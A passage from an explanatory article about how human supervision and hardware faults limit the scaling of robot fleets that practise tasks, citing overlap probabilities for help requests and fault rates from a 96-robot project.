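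Corrections reduce the number further, because robots can need help at the same time. If each of eight robots independently needs help 5% of the time, two or more will need it at once about 6% of the time. If each needs help 20% of the time, the chance of overlap rises to about 50%. A weak policy therefore makes practice less efficient, because the robot succeeds less often and takes up more of its supervisor's attention.

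The 96-robot project may have reached this limit. When its researchers trained policies on corrections, adding robots eventually stopped improving performance on two tasks and reduced it on a third. They suggest that people couldn't monitor all the robots closely enough, although the data also changed in other ways. Gao and colleagues warn against simply intervening less, because withholding help that a robot needs can make it less safe.

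Large fleets also need people for repairs. With 96 robots running, a fault occurred every 22 minutes on average, or about once every 35 hours for each robot. Software restarted a failed robot's control program while the others kept practising, so the fleet lost only 1.3% of its total robot time to faults. But the software couldn't replace a broken part or put the phone back on the table.
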